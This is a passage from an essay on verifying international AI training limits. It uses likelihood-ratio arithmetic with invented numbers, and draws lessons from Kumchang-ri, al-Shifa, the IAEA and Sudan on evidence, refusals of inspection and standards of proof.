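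## How separate pieces of evidence become a finding of violation

Inspectors can prove that a state hid a datacenter by checking the register, but a charge of prohibited training usually has to rest on several pieces of evidence that are each inconclusive. The verifier can combine them using likelihood ratios, starting with the initial odds of a violation and multiplying by the ratio for each piece of evidence in turn.

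The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one large datacenter in a hundred does prohibited training, so the odds that a given one does are 1 to 99. A verifier discovers a site that its operator never declared. If all violators hide their sites and a tenth of innocent operators do too, hiding is 10 times as common among violators, a likelihood ratio of 10. A meter then picks up a training-like rhythm in the site's power use. This happens at 96 percent of violators' sites and 20 percent of innocent ones, a ratio of 4.8. The 20 percent is far above the 1 percent false-alarm rate in simulations because some innocent sites do permitted training or batch inference. Inspectors then obtain internal documents about a banned run and corroborate parts of them. Such documents turn up at 60 percent of violators' sites and 3 percent of innocent ones, where they may be forgeries or plans that nobody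 carried out, so the ratio is 20.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The operator never declared the site | 10 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Training-like power pattern | 4.8 | 48 to 99 | 33% |
| Corroborated internal documents | 20 | 960 to 99 | 91% |

Each probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both numbers, so the last probability is 960 ÷ (960 + 99), or 91 percent.

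On these numbers, before the documents appear, a secret datacenter with the electrical signature of AI training is still twice as likely to be innocent as to be running prohibited training, even though a news report of the same evidence would sound damning.

The result also depends on the starting odds, which nobody can estimate from experience. If one large datacenter in a thousand does prohibited training, the same three pieces of evidence give a 49 percent probability of a violation. If one in ten does, the probability is 99 percent. Two honest analysts could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still reach different verdicts because one trusts the accused state less.

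### When several signs have one cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. To be exact, each ratio has to be right for sites that already show all the earlier evidence. The ratio of 4.8 compares violators with innocent sites in general, but the verifier is looking at an undeclared site. Suppose most innocent operators who hide a datacenter are armies that secretly train small, lawful models. The rhythm might then appear at 60 percent of undeclared innocent sites, which cuts its ratio to 1.6. Army files about lawful runs, full of code names, are also easy to mistake for evidence of a banned one, so suppose the ratio for the documents falls to 4. The odds become

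(1 ÷ 99) × 10 × 1.6 × 4 = 64 ÷ 99,

which is a probability of 39 percent instead of 91. The verifier has the same evidence as before, but a lawful military secret could now account for all of it.

Counting the same evidence twice is a simpler mistake. If two intelligence services pass on the documents, and both got them from the same dismissed engineer, the second report adds no evidence. A careless verifier will still multiply by 20 a second time and arrive at 99.5 percent.

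### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

American analysts ran into the problem of shared causes when assessing North Korea in the 1990s. The 1994 Agreed Framework committed North Korea to freezing its nuclear operations at Yongbyon in return for economic and diplomatic concessions. The analysts later suspected that it was building a replacement in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the nuclear security organisation NTI, lists the reasons. Satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines there in 1989. The military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. The heaps of excavated soil implied room for a reactor, and the dams and pipeline could have been part of its cooling system.

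FAS's *Kumchangni* quotes a South Korean opposition politician who said the dam, the electric wiring and the elite engineers proved the site was nuclear. He expected North Korea to produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

These signs fit a reactor, but most of them also fit any large underground military project. An army digging a command post or an arms factory would also use its best construction crew, pile up soil, and bring in water and power. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, made a similar point in *North Korea's Underground Construction* before anyone had been inside. Quinones had seen on visits that the country used underground facilities for many purposes, and wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

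The intelligence agencies disagreed about the same pictures. According to CNN (2013), the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency insisted that the site proved North Korea was cheating. A senior official who looked at the agency's evidence could "easily see innocent explanations" for almost all of it. Another recalled that the agency dropped more of its caveats as it took its case higher in the government. After the *New York Times* published the suspicion in August 1998, Charles Kartman, the American envoy, spoke publicly of "compelling evidence", according to CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*. Ten years later, officials were much more careful about al-Kibar and stated their confidence in each claim separately.

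A team of 14 Americans finally entered the tunnels in May 1999. The State Department reported that they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex and saw no attempt to hide any part of it (statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999). Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. American experts concluded that the space was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing, though FAS notes that North Korea could have converted it with substantial modifications.

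Sceptics argued that North Korea had removed equipment before the visit, since satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site beforehand. The State Department's spokesman replied that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would install such equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the tunnels unchanged and empty a year later. The tunnels' purpose remains unclear, though one defector claimed that they ventilated an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away.

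Gary Samore, the White House official who had urged the administration to make Kumchang-ri a major issue, later called this "the biggest mistake I made in my career as a civil servant". He may be too hard on himself, because the evidence justified asking for an inspection, and the inspection settled the most urgent question. The mistake was claiming publicly that the evidence had already answered that question.

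### What a refused inspection shows

North Korea resisted for months before letting anyone see a tunnel that turned out to be empty. It said the site served national security, and in November 1998 American negotiators left unsatisfied with its response. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that North Korea asked for $300 million before agreeing in March 1999 to a visit. American officials said they would not pay for access, but the deal included a project to improve potato farming, and large shipments of food followed.

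Syria also refused inspectors, and it had built a reactor. A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation the more often innocent states refuse too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of a violation is already 33 percent and that 90 percent of violators refuse or stall. If 30 percent of innocent states do the same, violators are 3 times as likely to do so, and the probability of a violation rises to 59 percent. If 75 percent of innocent states do, violators are only 1.2 times as likely, and the probability rises to 37 percent.

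Innocent states have good reasons to refuse inspection. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access which reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its chips, which sites serve its intelligence agencies, and how a leading company organises its research. A government may also refuse because it expects one inspection to lead to many more, or because, like North Korea, it has realised that it can demand something in return for access to a suspicious site.

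A verifier can learn more by offering alternatives. A state that fears spying should be willing to discuss inspectors from a third country, or a check that reveals only whether its files pass. If it rejects every arrangement, fear of spying becomes a less convincing excuse. Syria turned down IAEA offers that would have protected its military secrets, while North Korea eventually let the Americans inspect as they thought necessary. A treaty can also remove some doubt by making refusal a breach, for example by setting a deadline for access, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

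Delay also reduces the value of a clean result. In the example, inspectors who arrive promptly find documents at 60 percent of violators' sites and 3 percent of innocent ones. If they find none, the ratio is 40 ÷ 97, or 0.41, and the probability of a violation falls from 33 percent to 17. If two months of stalling meant they would find documents at only 10 percent of violators' sites, the ratio for finding none would be 0.93, and the probability would fall only to 31 percent. An innocent state that stalls therefore loses most of the benefit of a clean result. At Kumchang-ri, inspectors could still answer the sceptics by pointing to bare rock after months of delay, but they could not do the same with an empty folder on a disk.

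Refusing access can also block a finding of violation. In 2016 Sudan kept peacekeepers out of Jebel Marra, where Amnesty International said the army had used chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, said it could draw no conclusions without further evidence. *Beyond Access* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the loss of access, monitoring data or records as the real test of nuclear safeguards. If an inspectorate never draws an inference from a refusal, violators have an easy way to avoid a finding.

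### One soil sample in Khartoum

In August 1998, the month the Kumchang-ri story became public, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The United States said the factory was producing EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in a chemists' news magazine, reports that officials described only one piece of physical evidence, a soil sample from near the plant, and released almost nothing else. The sample was supposedly collected two months before the attack, and a laboratory analysed it a month later.

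To justify the strike, the sample had to support a whole chain of claims:

1. It came from where the collector said.
2. The laboratory identified the chemical correctly.
3. The chemical came from the factory.
4. The factory made it, rather than storing it or handling it once.
5. The purpose was a weapon.

If each step were 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 percent (0.9^5 = 0.59). A second laboratory could have checked the identification, and more samples from different places would have helped establish the factory's role, but neither would have shown what the chemical was for.

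Engineers and diplomats disputed the claim within days, and the German ambassador said that the factory made only medicines. No public evidence has since confirmed that it made anything for chemical weapons. The strike destroyed much of what inspectors would have wanted to examine. Unlike Kumchang-ri, al-Shifa was a working plant with an obvious civilian purpose, which makes it the closer parallel to a datacenter. The accuser had to show that people had used ordinary equipment for a prohibited purpose, but relied on a single trace of the alleged activity.

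### Judging a state instead of a building

The IAEA assesses everything it knows about a state together to try to avoid depending on a single site or sample. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors measure, and all other information, including news, trade data and tips from other governments. Roughly once a year, they decide whether the state is keeping its obligations. If a state reports one quantity of uranium and its trading partners' records imply another, the comparison reveals the discrepancy even if every declared building is in order.

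The agency learned from failure that it needed to do this. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules considerably. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the system, which is encouraging, although the record would not include undiscovered violations.

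Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. The agency's database of public information may be the easiest to copy. It collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks it by likely relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec thinks voluntary reports from AI companies are somewhat harder to arrange. A compulsory, itemised list of the hardware in every datacenter is harder still, because it requires an authority that can demand one.

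With such a system, a verifier could compare the undeclared datacenter with the rest of the state's record. If the state's chip imports match its register everywhere else, the site may be a local failure. If 60,000 imported chips are missing and engineers have been disappearing from its leading laboratories, the same site looks much more suspicious. The analysts would still need to check whether pieces of evidence share a cause, since ten news articles may all repeat one leak. They may also judge the same facts more harshly in a country they already distrust.

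### Who makes the finding

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, points out that people who apply nuclear history to AI often mix two kinds of verification. In nonproliferation, the IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian and tries to detect any diversion of material in time. In arms control, states that have agreed on limits check one another, and each decides whether what it observes is consistent with the agreement. Panda and McKeon say that both kinds have run into political obstacles more than technical ones, and they expect the same for AI.

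How much proof is enough depends on who has to be convinced. A government in a two-party agreement mainly has to convince itself, and it can use secret intelligence. An international inspectorate has to convince dozens of governments, some of them friends of the accused, with evidence it can show them. It also has to admit doubt, as the IAEA did when it called the Syrian building "very likely" a reactor.

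An inspectorate applies the same method to everyone, which is an advantage if people trust its staff. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a verifier from a country with leading AI companies could go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. It suggests Australia, which has no such companies, as a contributor to a multilateral body, but acknowledges that Beijing would not see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States.

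In the IAEA's system, inspectors report and a board of governments decides. This gives the decision more authority, but governments have reasons to protect allies. Requiring consensus is worse, because the accused state can veto a finding against itself. In 1996 a single state blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Australia got around the block by taking the draft to the UN General Assembly. The same tactic might produce a public condemnation of a state that vetoed a finding, but it would not give inspectors access.

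Many treaties leave the judgment to individual governments. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies arms control at Uppsala University, found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the ban on biological weapons has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it until defectors exposed the programme. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) note that inspections happen automatically under some treaties and only on request under others. Automatic inspections are diplomatically easier because nobody has to make an accusation first.

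A government that acts alone can be right and still fail to convince others. In April 2025 the United States determined under its own law that Sudan had used chemical weapons the year before. Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that the United States had already sanctioned Sudan's army chief in January without publishing evidence, and that Sudan complained it had bypassed the OPCW. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* reports that a France 24 investigation that November found strong evidence of chlorine attacks. The OPCW told The National (2026) that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification by September 2026.

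The wording also became more careful as more evidence appeared. RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) describes the signs as "strongly consistent with a chemical weapons program" but warns that visual evidence alone cannot definitively verify the stockpile. A former OPCW official told The National that adapting gas canisters as munitions is a breach even if no one fires them. Hiding AI chips can likewise be a breach in itself.

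### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, Moscow and Washington disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven. To see how much the number mattered, suppose that instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. They would have a 20 percent chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 42 percent chance with seven. A sceptic could say that even seven inspections would usually miss all five tests. A supporter could reply that inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, and that few governments would accept a 20 percent chance of exposure every year.

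Daley cites a related example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating made the treaty unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard this would be to do and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides had real science behind them, but science could not determine how much risk to accept.

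A limit on training would raise the same kind of dispute. Negotiators would have to agree how large a hidden run the verifier must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". The dispute can also escalate when fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access.

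*Verification for International AI Governance* lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges of verification. One authentic training record can prove a violation, but no number of clean inspections can prove that there has never been one. If a treaty required such proof, every party would be found in violation.

Daley proposes that both sides test detection methods together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. Scientists did this for the later test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

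### Accusing too early or waiting too long

The right standard of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of acting against an innocent state, and W the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of a violation is above

F ÷ (F + W).

For a request to inspect, F is small. If W is ten times as large, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent. The site in the first example only just reaches that threshold, because nobody declared it. For a military strike, F might be nine times W, which makes the threshold 90 percent. The corroborated documents would barely meet it, and only if the evidence was independent.

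The case for acting early is strongest when a training run is short. Daley writes that a system that detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A verifier who insists on 90 percent certainty about a three-day run will almost always be too late. Patient governments can miss a very large violation for years, as they did with Iraq and the Soviet biological weapons programme.

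False accusations also do lasting damage. The Kumchang-ri affair nearly ended American funding for the Agreed Framework, which was keeping Yongbyon frozen, over a site that did not violate it. It also left many officials sceptical of later intelligence about North Korea. In an AI treaty, an accuser might respond to a supposed violation by resuming its own large training runs. The accused state would then do the same, starting the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

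People who think that a single banned run could lead to human extinction might set W at a thousand times F, which would put the threshold at about 0.1 percent. That is below the 1 percent at which the first example started, so the verifier would have to act against every large datacenter in the world, declared or not. This may be sensible if the action is an inspection or a demand for records, but it is absurd if the action is an attack, because F would then include the harm from a war between nuclear powers, which may be about as large as the harm the attack was meant to prevent. Panda and McKeon warn that governments find it harder to put worst cases out of their minds as the stakes rise, and they regard avoiding worst-case thinking as a purpose of good verification.

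Each response should probably have its own standard of proof. A few percent chance of a violation could justify questions and an inspection. A higher chance could justify switching the chips off under supervision, which would stop any prohibited run but cost an innocent operator some weeks of income. The verifier could pay compensation if there turned out to be no violation, which would also give honest states less reason to resist. Public accusations and trade penalties should require evidence that other governments can examine, and the use of force should require far stronger evidence.
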